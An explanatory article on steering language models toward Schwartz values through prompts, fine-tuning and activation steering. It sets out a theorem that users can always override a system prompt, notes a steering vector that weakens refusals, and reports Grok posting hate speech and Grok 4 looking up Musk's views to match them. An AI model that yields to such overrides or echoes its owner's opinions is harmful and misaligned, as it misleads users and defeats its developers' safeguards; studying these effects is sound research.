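# Steering language models toward values: what probes, activation steering and explanations add to prompting

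## What does it mean to steer a language model toward a value?

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Steering it toward a value means changing the model, or the text it receives, so that its answers give more weight to a chosen priority, such as security, tradition, pleasure or the welfare of other people. Most developers and users do this by writing the value into the prompt, particularly the system prompt, which holds instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that the model has been trained to follow. Researchers have also built tools that read or alter the numbers inside a model while it generates text.

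Advice questions show most clearly why the choice of value matters, because many of them have no correct answer. Suppose someone writes, "I have a secure job, and a start-up wants me for a risky one I would love. Should I go?" One sensible answer focuses on savings, rent and the value of a steady contract, while another focuses on the chance to do work the person has chosen. Both answers can rely on the same facts and still put different values first.

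### From the question to the answer

The model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the list at "risky" can come to reflect that the sentence is about a job. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

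- list after attention = list before + attention update
- list after the MLP = list after attention + MLP update

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running total, which every layer reads from and adds to. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model often used in research on values, an activation has 3,584 numbers (Han, Lim and colleagues, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, 2025).

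After the last layer, the model compares the activation at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the only tokens that could follow "I think you should" were "stay", with a score of 2, and "go", with a score of 1. Softmax would give "stay" about 73% and "go" about 27%. If something inside the model raised the score of "go" by one point, each would have a probability of 50%.

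The program then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different tries. An early "stay" strongly affects the rest of the answer because every later token has to continue a text that already advises staying.

### Where someone can intervene

There are four places to intervene in the chain, and the prompt is the easiest. A developer who adds "this user cares a great deal about security" adds tokens that pass through the layers like any others. The instruction works only to the extent that training has made the model responsive to it.

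Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers set by training that its layers use to compute their updates. A developer could train the model on pairs of answers to career questions, where one answer favours security and the other does not. The resulting preference would persist in every later conversation without any instruction.

Activation steering changes the residual stream while the model is answering, usually by adding a vector, and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. The change lasts as long as someone applies it, and its strength is adjustable. Finally, someone can select among the model's outputs, for instance by generating ten answers and keeping the one that a second program scores highest for security. Selection doesn't change the model's computation, so it can only find an answer the model could already give.

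Anyone can edit a prompt, but changing weights or activations requires access to the model itself, which companies often keep closed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared prompts, activation steering and fine-tuning on open models, but could test only the prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### The Schwartz values

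Steering a model toward a value such as security first requires defining that value. Most of the research takes its definitions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who derives basic human values from the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive. The first version of his theory has ten values.

| Value | What a person who holds it seeks | Higher-order group |
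|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation |
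| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The values form a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction, at the top. One action can serve two neighbouring values, but pursuing a value gets in the way of those on the opposite side. The job question involves a conflict between security and two values almost directly opposite it, self-direction and stimulation. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many pieces as they find useful. The refined theory divides it into 19 and separates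 personal security, which the job question concerns, from the security of society.

The theory describes what people care about, without treating any value as better than another. In an essay for a general audience, Schwartz (2022) explains that each person ranks the values by importance, and that the trade-off among the relevant ones guides action. Poole and Jahanbakhsh make the same point about models, saying that no value on the circle is good or bad in itself. Steering a model toward security therefore changes its advice, which will suit some people and not others, but doesn't make the model safer or better.

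### How researchers measure a value in an answer

An answer can express a value through what it recommends, the reasons it gives and the drawbacks it treats as important. Its vocabulary is a poor guide, because an answer can use the word "security" three times and still recommend the start-up. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore instruct their automatic rater to ignore the names of values and score only the advice and its reasoning.

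Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is a common instrument for measuring values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important "to have a good time" (hedonism), and respondents mark how much that person is like them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Researchers average the items for each value and usually subtract the respondent's overall mean, because the order of the values matters more than the raw scores. The PVQ is imprecise even for people. Schwartz reports that the 40-item version cleanly separated all ten values in only 44% of samples, and the newer 57-item version did so in 80%.

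A worse problem with models is that the questionnaire may not predict what they write. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models two versions of the PVQ. They also measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to real users' questions. Human raters had already linked these replies to particular values. The two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. Part of the explanation seems to be that models can recognize what the questionnaire items measure. When asked which value an item measured, they did well on the PVQ (about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and very poorly on the realistic replies (0.09). A model can therefore give consistent, agreeable answers to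 a questionnaire without favoring the same values in its advice. However, the replies were fixed in advance, so the study did not test what the models write freely.

Open-ended dilemmas, in which two values conflict and the model has to give advice, are closer to actual use. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put 1,440 such questions to ten models and compared the results with the same models' PVQ profiles. All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in the dilemmas, and nine gave conformity lower priority. Security gained priority in five models and lost it in the other five. A model's PVQ score for security is therefore a poor predictor of what it will advise the person with the job offer.

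Dilemmas are also limited as tests because researchers build them to contain a conflict of values. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a model sort 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot users, it classed only 92 as requests for personal advice, and 23 of those as containing such a conflict. They consider this count conservative because conflicts can also arise in other tasks or later in a conversation. Even so, a tool that does well on a thousand dilemmas has been tested on only a small part of real use, and the dilemmas don't show how it affects the rest.

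When there are thousands of free-form answers, a second language model usually judges which values each one expresses. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions per value with the help of GPT-4o, then used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer put the target value first. Other judges give a grade, such as the 1-to-6 rating that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use for each of the 19 values.

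These judges can be trusted only as far as people agree among themselves, and people agree only moderately on values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently picked the main Schwartz value of each of 1,000 short Russian texts, and they chose the same one 62.4% of the time. Their disagreements look more like close calls than confusion, since at least one of them agreed with the reference label for 95% of the texts. The judge in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) first detects which values a text contains and then scores the text's stance on them. Its agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two humans reached 0.75 on detection and 0.81 on stance. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rater had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings.

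Baseline scores are also high. In the same human study, people gave unsteered answers an average of 3.2 out of 6 for how strongly they expressed values unrelated to the scenario. A score of 4 for security therefore means little without the unsteered model's score on the same question. Judges of this quality can compare two methods over thousands of answers, but their rating of any single answer is weak evidence.

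### Concepts as directions

Tools that work on activations need some idea of where in those 3,584 numbers a value might be represented. Most rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by giving each concept its own vector and treating an activation as the sum of the vectors for the concepts present.

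A two-dimensional example shows how this would work. Suppose an activation is (2, −1) and security is the direction (0.8, 0.6), an arrow of length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a reading of how much security the activation contains, 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.6 = 1. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, does much the same with thousands of numbers. Steering toward security means adding a multiple of the arrow to the activation. Adding 1.5 times the arrow changes the activation to (3.2, −0.1) and raises its security reading from 1 to 2.5. A second concept whose arrow is (−0.6, 0.8), at a right angle to the first, has a reading of −2 both before and after the change. If every value had a direction at right angles to all the others, one could increase security without changing the readings for other values. Schwartz's circle gives a reason to doubt that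 values are this independent, since it ties each one to its neighbours and its opposites.

The hypothesis has a strong form, that models represent all concepts this way, and a weak form, that they represent some. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list supporting findings for sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning, among others, but consider the strong form refuted. In the best-known exception, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes four days after Saturday. A single direction cannot represent an order that returns to its start. Researchers are still examining this case. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) used some 50,000 text excerpts ending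 in a weekday to test whether activations that seem to fall between two days reflect movement around a ring or only a shift caused by the preceding words.

For values, the weak form is the one that matters, and it has to be checked case by case. Lee and colleagues note that the mathematical arguments for linearity cover only a model's last layer, while most steering is done in the middle layers. They also show that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on defining the concept as the model does. Simple probes on a network trained on the board game Othello were only 62–75% correct at telling black pieces from white, but 99% correct at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Jin and colleagues explicitly assume that values are directions. The most encouraging evidence is from Han and colleagues, who extracted a direction for each of the ten values from Qwen2.5-7B and projected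 them onto a plane. The directions grouped roughly as Schwartz's four higher-order groups predict, though the match was looser for the ten individual values.

### Three different goals

Giving a model a value can mean different things. The most modest aim is to get the model to express the value, for example by giving security real weight when asked about the job offer. On current evidence, this is not hard. When Zhang and colleagues told models to argue for one side of a dilemma or the other, the expressed value moved in the requested direction on both sides in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value.

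The same result is a problem for anyone who wants the value to hold under pressure. A model that moves toward security on request will usually move away again on request, for example when the user insists or when it is told that staying is cowardly. Pressure can also push a model toward a value nobody asked for. Zhang and colleagues found that models facing a binding choice with high stakes and little time gave less weight to pleasure and more to security and getting things done. Jin and colleagues designed their method to keep the target value in place even when a prompt argues for its opposite. Whether that is welcome depends on whose value it is. A company may want a value to withstand every user, while a user who has changed their mind about the risky job wants the advice to change too.

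A model can express the same value for different reasons. It may recommend staying in a job because the system prompt told it to be cautious, because training left it cautious about careers, or because the user mentioned a mortgage. Han and colleagues call a value prompted when an instruction elicits it and intrinsic when the model expresses it unasked, and they find that the two rely on partly different mechanisms inside the model. Questionnaires and judges score only the text, so the same answer gets the same score whatever its cause.

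## Why might a prompt not be enough?

Prompting is the default because it works even on closed models, uses a few extra tokens per answer, and takes effect as soon as someone edits the text. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) point out that a prompt can also change with the people in the conversation, while values trained into the weights stay the same for everyone. A developer can swap one sentence to have the same model advise one user with security in mind and another with stimulation in mind.

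### How well does asking work?

Abbo and Belpaeme tested almost the simplest possible value prompt. They gave 1,000 everyday dialogues to Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, a small open model without the usual moral guardrails, and had it write the next turn. A neutral prompt asked only for a short response. A second prompt also asked that the response align with a named value, and they ran it once for each of the ten Schwartz values. A classifier then judged whether the value was present before and after the model's reply.

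A dialogue earned one point if the reply added the value or kept it, lost half a point if the value never appeared, and lost a full point if the value disappeared. For self-direction, the value prompt produced 550 replies that added the value, 292 that kept it, 140 in which it never appeared and 18 in which it disappeared. The total was 550 + 292 − 70 − 18 = 754 points. The lowest possible total was −655 and the highest 1,000, so 754 becomes 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The neutral prompt scored 0.39.

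The average over all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83, and every value improved. Conformity improved least, from 0.44 to 0.54, and almost half of the replies written to express it still did not. The result comes from one dated model and a weak classifier. Self-direction improved most, but the classifier labelled it correctly only 52% of the time on test data.

An older IBM benchmark, *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), found prompting less effective. The researchers put statements of a trait, such as agreeableness, into the system prompts of six small models as principles to follow. They then asked each model whether it would say other statements of the same kind. On average, a single principle moved Llama 3 8B by 22% of the possible range toward a trait or 56% away from it. For Granite 7B, the figures were 5% and 16%. Part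 of the asymmetry arises because a model that already answers agreeably has little room to become more agreeable.

Those models are now outdated, and the ten that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 nearly always moved toward the value they were told to argue for. A prompt can therefore almost certainly shift what a model expresses. The arguments for adding other tools concern how precisely people can control that shift, what it reveals about the model, and whether it survives a change of wording, a long conversation or a user who disagrees.

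### Sensitivity to wording

If a model holds a value in any useful sense, rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer much. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes cases where rewording does change the answer. In one study, trivial edits such as new labels for the answer options could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. In another, such edits changed how often a model chose a single moral category by as much as 164%. A developer who has tested a value prompt on only one phrasing of the job question would therefore know little about how it works on another.

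Changes in wording have a smaller effect when prompts concern values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five wordings of each of its tasks and measured variation as the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Scores on the Schwartz questionnaire varied by 9.3%, so a value with an average score of 4 would typically move by about 0.37. Decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. In two further tasks, the prompt singled out one value and offered four actions, each linked to a different value, and variation was below 2%. Those tasks are the closest to steering by prompt, so this result considerably weakens the argument that sensitivity to wording makes prompts insufficient.

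Averages can hide changes in individual answers, however. If rewording turns one answer from "stay" to "go" and another from "go" to "stay", the average doesn't move. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) relies on this when it argues that ten phrasings of a question may get ten different answers whose mean still reveals an underlying tendency. That mean is good enough for a researcher describing a model, but the person with the job offer asks once and sees only one answer. Even identical wording can produce different answers, so Norhashim and Hahn (2024), in *Measuring Human-AI Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the same moral scenarios many times and counted consistency as part of alignment. They reasoned that nobody would call a model aligned with a value it upholds half the time.

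Fine-tuning and steering share most of this problem. The model still receives the question as text, so a change in phrasing can affect its answer. Only prompting depends on the wording of an instruction, but the result of fine-tuning similarly depends on the training examples, and a value vector depends on the texts from which researchers compute it.

### Long conversations

A system prompt comes at the start of a conversation, and a model may follow it less closely as the conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other and drifted significantly from their assigned behaviour within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suspected attention decay. Attention in each layer divides a fixed total of weight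 among the earlier tokens, so the system prompt's share can shrink as tokens are added. If the weight were divided evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of it in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1% in one of 10,000. Real models spread attention very unevenly, so attention decay remains a hypothesis about the cause.

Newer models drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 frontier models from ten organizations in long coding sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Some models lost their usual assistant manner almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary, as coding tools do when the text gets too long, did not reliably restore it. Inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens helped on every model, and repeating the instructions worked just as well on the study's test questions.

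That remedy is itself a prompt. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that reminders of the goal reduced drift, and that drift levelled off even without them. So a developer who wants a model to keep giving security the same weight through a long conversation can have the software repeat the instruction every few turns. These studies mostly measured persona, tone and obedience to instructions, so an instruction about a Schwartz value might fade faster or slower.

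A character trained by fine-tuning can also drift during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models with no system prompt talked to another model playing the user, in 100 conversations per topic of up to 15 turns each. During coding and writing, the models' activations stayed close to those typical of the trained assistant character, but they moved well away when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. People who want personal advice may well have emotional conversations like these. Activation steering has a possible advantage here, because the software can add the vector at every token, however long the conversation gets. Researchers still have to measure whether its effect on the advice also stays constant.

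### A user who pushes the other way

Drift can be unintentional, but a user can also deliberately argue against the system prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, the user can always override the prompt.

In a toy example, a model's text comes from one of two writers, a careful one with a prior weight of 0.999 and a reckless one with 0.001. The user adds sentences to the prompt, each four times as likely to come from the reckless writer as from the careful one. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds that the writer is the reckless one by four.

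| Sentences added | Odds, reckless to careful | Weight of the reckless writer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 64 : 999 | 6% |
| 5 | 1,024 : 999 | 51% |
| 8 | 65,536 : 999 | 98.5% |

Five sentences make a one-in-a-thousand behaviour as likely as not. If further training made the reckless writer a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the user would need only five more sentences, or ten in total. A system prompt works the same way in the other direction. Three sentences that each favour the careful writer fourfold would raise the number the user needs from five to eight.

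Wolf and colleagues write the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the prior weight of the ill-behaved part, 0.001 in the example. Their main theorem guarantees that some prompt brings the model's average behaviour score to within ε of the ill-behaved part's level or below it, and that this prompt need be no longer than

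(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

The number β measures how strongly an average sentence from the ill-behaved part indicates that it came from that part. In the toy case, β is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making a behaviour much rarer makes the required prompt only slightly longer.

The proof assumes that the ill-behaved part has some weight, however small, and behaves badly whatever text comes before. It also assumes that this part's sentences stay distinguishable from those of the well-behaved part by at least β on average, however long the text gets. Every sentence must have a true score for the behaviour, from −1 to +1, and the model's weights must stay fixed. With some further conditions, Wolf and colleagues show that a protective system prompt only lengthens the text an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the prompt's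 own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also increase the amount the attacker has to write. Generating n answers and keeping the best one adds (log n)/β sentences to the bound, which in the toy case is two sentences for the best of 16.

The researchers tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so they used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, to make a disagreeable copy, then fed the copy's text to the original model. The original became disagreeable too after roughly three sentences, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the version without alignment training. They conjecture that this training may make unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

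The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, but it leaves much unsettled about real models. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from a part of the model that no user can reach, and the disagreeable copy is only a substitute for that part. Splitting a model into two writers is a choice about how to describe it. A model that has learned to give the developer's text priority over the user's may not treat the user's sentences as evidence in the way the calculation requires. The developer can also limit prompt length or run a filter outside the model. The guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes, but advice about a job takes several paragraphs.

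The theorem doesn't justify replacing prompts with training, because Wolf and colleagues wrote it mainly about models that had already been through alignment training. It covers prompting, fine-tuning and selection among outputs. It doesn't cover activation steering, because steering changes the computation while the model is running. Wolf and colleagues say in their conference slides that steering might remedy the weakness, but they don't prove it. With values, giving way is also sometimes right, as when a user has changed their mind about the risky job.

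### Grok in July 2025

Instructions within a prompt can also conflict. The best-documented case in a deployed system is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies on the social network X when users tag it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed code that ran before the model, and the change added an old set of instructions to Grok's prompt. These instructions, listed in a full copy of xAI's statement on the site *groks instructies*, described Grok as "maximally based and truth seeking" and extremely skeptical of mainstream authority and media. They also told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging.

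The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without being prompted to, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m. on July 8, about 16 hours after the update.

xAI's staff experimented with the instructions, including by removing parts of them, and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect a post's tone and to be human and engaging. The company said these lines led Grok to ignore its core values to engage the user, and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech. xAI deleted the added instructions, simulated the posts and threads that had set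 off the replies, and added more monitoring and pre-release checks. It also promised to publish the new system prompt.

This is the company's own account, in which it explicitly denies that the underlying model was at fault. The fact-checking site PolitiFact attributed Grok's repeated scandals to its training material as well as its instructions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. Google had a broadly similar failure in February 2024, when its Gemini image generator, set up to show a diverse range of people, did so even for Nazi-era German soldiers.

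The Grok case does not fit well with the claim that prompts are too weak. If xAI's account is right, a few lines of text were strong enough to override the values the company intended. But nobody foresaw how those lines would work together. In a thread full of hate speech, the instruction to "reflect the tone of the post" conflicts with almost any value a company would want to keep, even though it reads like harmless style advice. Because prompts are easy to edit, xAI could put untested text live overnight, and could also remove the fault quickly. Had xAI trained the same tendency into the weights, it would probably have needed new training or an older version of the model to remove it.

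### Mixtures of values

People rarely want one value to override all others. Suppose the person with the job offer wants security to count about twice as much as self-direction. A developer can write that into the prompt, but "twice as much" has no agreed meaning for advice. It could mean writing twice as many sentences about savings as about freedom, or recommending that the person stay in two out of three such cases.

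Adding principles to a prompt is a poor way to control how strongly it steers a model. Miehling and colleagues added principles one at a time and found that more principles generally had more effect, but the effect levelled off early in the more capable models, and with Phi-3 Medium an extra principle sometimes reduced it. It is plausible that prompts also handle mixtures of values badly, but these experiments offer little direct support for that claim, because neither Miehling and colleagues nor Abbo and Belpaeme steered toward two values at once.

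Fine-tuning has much the same difficulty, because someone has to decide what the mixture looks like to write or choose training answers that show it. Activation steering at least has a numerical setting, the steering strength, but doubling it need not double the weight of security in the advice, and changing the strength of one value may also affect its neighbours on Schwartz's circle.

### Different causes behind the same answer

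A week after the July incident, xAI described another fault in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic to match the company. A user who saw only the final answer could not have told whether the model had weighed the arguments or looked up the owner's opinion. xAI again responded by changing the prompts.

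A high score under a value prompt can mostly reflect the model's ordinary behaviour. In Abbo and Belpaeme's study, replies scored 0.93 for universalism when the prompt asked for it, but they had already scored 0.81 with a neutral prompt. The value prompt therefore added only 0.12, which the 0.93 score alone would not have shown.

Comparing answers with and without the instruction can show that the prompt made a difference, but not how. This matters because advice that depends on the instruction may change when the instruction's influence fades or the user objects, while advice the model would have given anyway probably won't. A fine-tuned model's answers are just as ambiguous, since training on cautious career advice could teach it to value security or merely to repeat certain phrases about savings. With activation steering, the developer knows which vector was added but not what the later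 layers did with it. Norhashim and Hahn call finding out what a model is aligned with a problem of explainability. On that view, the ambiguity is a reason to examine the model's internals whichever method supplied the value, not a reason to prefer training or steering over a prompt.

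## Does a prompted value work like a learned one inside the model?

A model can give the same advice because of a value it was prompted to hold or because of an intrinsic one, which it expresses unasked. Han and colleagues compared the activations behind the two to see how far they rely on the same parts of the model. A "learned" value here means an inclination left by ordinary training, since nobody fine-tuned the models toward a particular value for this study.

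### Two vectors for each value

The study used 26,334 opening questions that real chatbot users had asked and that touch on Schwartz's values. For each value, the model answered once with an empty system prompt and once with one that told it to prioritize the value. The researchers drew the second prompt at random from 500 versions so the results would not depend on one phrasing. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer expressed the value. On a sample of 300, it agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time.

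Each answer is represented by its activations at one layer, averaged over all its tokens. The vector for a value is a difference in means. For security, it is the average activation of the answers that express security minus the average of those that don't. The unprompted answers give an intrinsic vector, and the prompted answers give a prompted vector.

The two vectors for a value point in partly the same direction. To find out what each one can do alone, the researchers subtracted the overlap:

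intrinsic remainder = **i** − [(**i** · **p**) / (**p** · **p**)] × **p**

Here **i** is the intrinsic vector, **p** is the prompted vector, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose **i** is (3, 1) and **p** is (2, 4). Then **i** · **p** = 6 + 4 = 10 and **p** · **p** = 4 + 16 = 20, so the fraction is 10/20 = 0.5 and the overlap is half of **p**, or (1, 2). Subtracting the overlap from **i** leaves (2, −1), which is at a right angle to **p**. With the roles swapped, the fraction is 10/10 = 1, and the prompted remainder is (2, 4) − (3, 1) = (−1, 3). Each remainder is 71% as long as the vector it came from. At any one layer, the two percentages are equal because they depend only on the angle between the vectors.

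### What each vector does without the other

The researchers then added each vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it answered Schwartz's questionnaire in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The table shows the average change from the unsteered model across the ten values and five languages. In the free-form version, the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored its answers.

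| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

With the overlap removed, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire and the intrinsic vector only 27%. Han and colleagues take this to suggest that prompted vectors contain additional information. But the two remainders did about equally well in the free-form answers, and questionnaire scores are a poor guide to what models write. On Llama 3.1 8B with a weaker push, however, the prompted remainder did better in free-form answers too, with an average gain of 0.35 compared with 0.03 for the intrinsic one. Some of this difference could come from vector length, because the researchers multiplied all the vectors for a model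 by the same number, which makes longer vectors push harder.

All the vectors came from English answers, so their effect in other languages suggests that they capture more than English vocabulary. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, questionnaire scores rose in English but mostly fell in the other four languages. In four more models, with up to 32 billion weights, both kinds of vector raised the average score, and the prompted vectors raised it more.

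### The shared part

For each value, the researchers also computed the axis along which the intrinsic and prompted vectors have most in common. These shared axes roughly match Schwartz's circle, as they should if they carry the meaning of the values. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the shared axes of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 for the four higher-order groups, against 0.56 for random directions. For the ten separate values, they scored 0.29 against 0.23, and the shared axes of the other two models tested barely beat random directions. The axes along which the two vectors differ do not form a circle.

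A second test amplified neurons, the individual units in a layer's MLP. Amplifying the neurons that align with the shared axes raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire scores by 1.44 on average, compared with 0.86 for neurons specific to the prompted vectors and 0.39 for neurons specific to the intrinsic vectors. Prompting for security therefore seems to draw on much of the same representation of security that the model uses without being prompted for it.

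### Varied wording

Steering with the intrinsic remainder, the part specific to intrinsic vectors, produced more varied language than steering with the prompted remainder. The number of different two-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number of such sequences, was 0.40 with the intrinsic remainder and 0.20 with the prompted one. The gap was much smaller with the full vectors, at 0.36 for intrinsic and 0.34 for prompted. When the target was achievement, frequent words included "work" and "project" under the intrinsic vector, and "achievement", "growth" and "goals" under the prompted vector. Unsteered answers were also less varied with a value prompt than without one.

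An experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that much of this narrowness depends on how the prompt is written, although they call it a fundamental property of steering by instruction. They made new vectors from prompts that describe behaviour without naming the value, such as a tendency to seek out difficult tasks. On a length-adjusted measure of variety, answers steered with these vectors scored 0.40, compared with 0.32 for the original prompted vectors and 0.42 for the intrinsic ones. However, inside the model, the new vectors favoured a much narrower vocabulary than the intrinsic vectors did. A developer who finds the advice repetitive could still try describing a person who checks their savings before every big decision, instead of writing "you value security".

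### A push to comply

The part specific to prompted vectors is less tied to any one value. Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from its prompted counterpart and compared the directions of the ten differences using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle. The average cosine was 0.476, whereas unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine close to 0. Prompts for different values, such as tradition and pleasure, thus add something similar to the activations, which the researchers interpret as a general push to comply with instructions.

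They tested this interpretation on tasks unrelated to values. One task asked for translations that presented a person of unstated gender as a man or a woman. Adding the average difference at the stronger of two settings raised the share of correct translations from 40% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 46% to 52% in Llama 3.1 8B. Results were less favourable on a benchmark of simple rules, such as using certain keywords or a set format. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 28.5% to 30.4%, but Llama's score fell from 30% to 15%. Adding the difference evidently makes a model more likely to go along with a request without making it better at carrying the request out. It can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

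The design may produce some of this result. The model was told to express the value in every answer in the prompted set, so the answers that did express it are also the ones in which it obeyed. Subtracting the other answers therefore leaves a mix of the value and obedience, whichever value the prompt named. This makes the compliance interpretation plausible, but also makes it less surprising that the ten differences look alike.

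### Does training go deeper?

Training changes a model's weights, so one might expect it to affect the model more deeply than a prompt does. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined this for political partisanship by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. That training included DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Tam had trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe scores the Republican one higher about 93% of the time. Tam used it to score both versions of the model on 84 sentence openings. The scores spanned a range of 1.75 for the untrained model and 0.40 for the trained one. The text changed too. Given the opening "Abortion access in America should be", the untrained model argued for a right to abortion, while the trained one called the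 topic complex and summarized both sides.

For finer detail, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Five features corresponded to recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. On the 84 openings, these features were sometimes active in the untrained model but never in the trained one. Tam then added two of them to the activations. With the anti-Biden feature added, the untrained model called federal diversity programs "a joke", but the trained model still described them neutrally.

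Tam concludes that training kept the partisan structure but disconnected it from the text. The evidence partly supports the first claim. The probe found the direction in the trained model, so training did not remove the information about party. But Tam trained no probe on the untrained model, and notes that its scores therefore have no definite partisan meaning, so the study can't show that the same direction existed before training. Tam also points out that steering shifted the partisan score equally in both versions, but adding a fixed vector would shift the score by the same amount in any model.

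Training greatly reduced the partisan direction's influence on ordinary answers, but a large enough push could restore it, so "severed" is too strong. In a companion study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam pushed the trained model along the whole direction instead of a single feature, and its answers changed. It completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system when pushed to the left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right.

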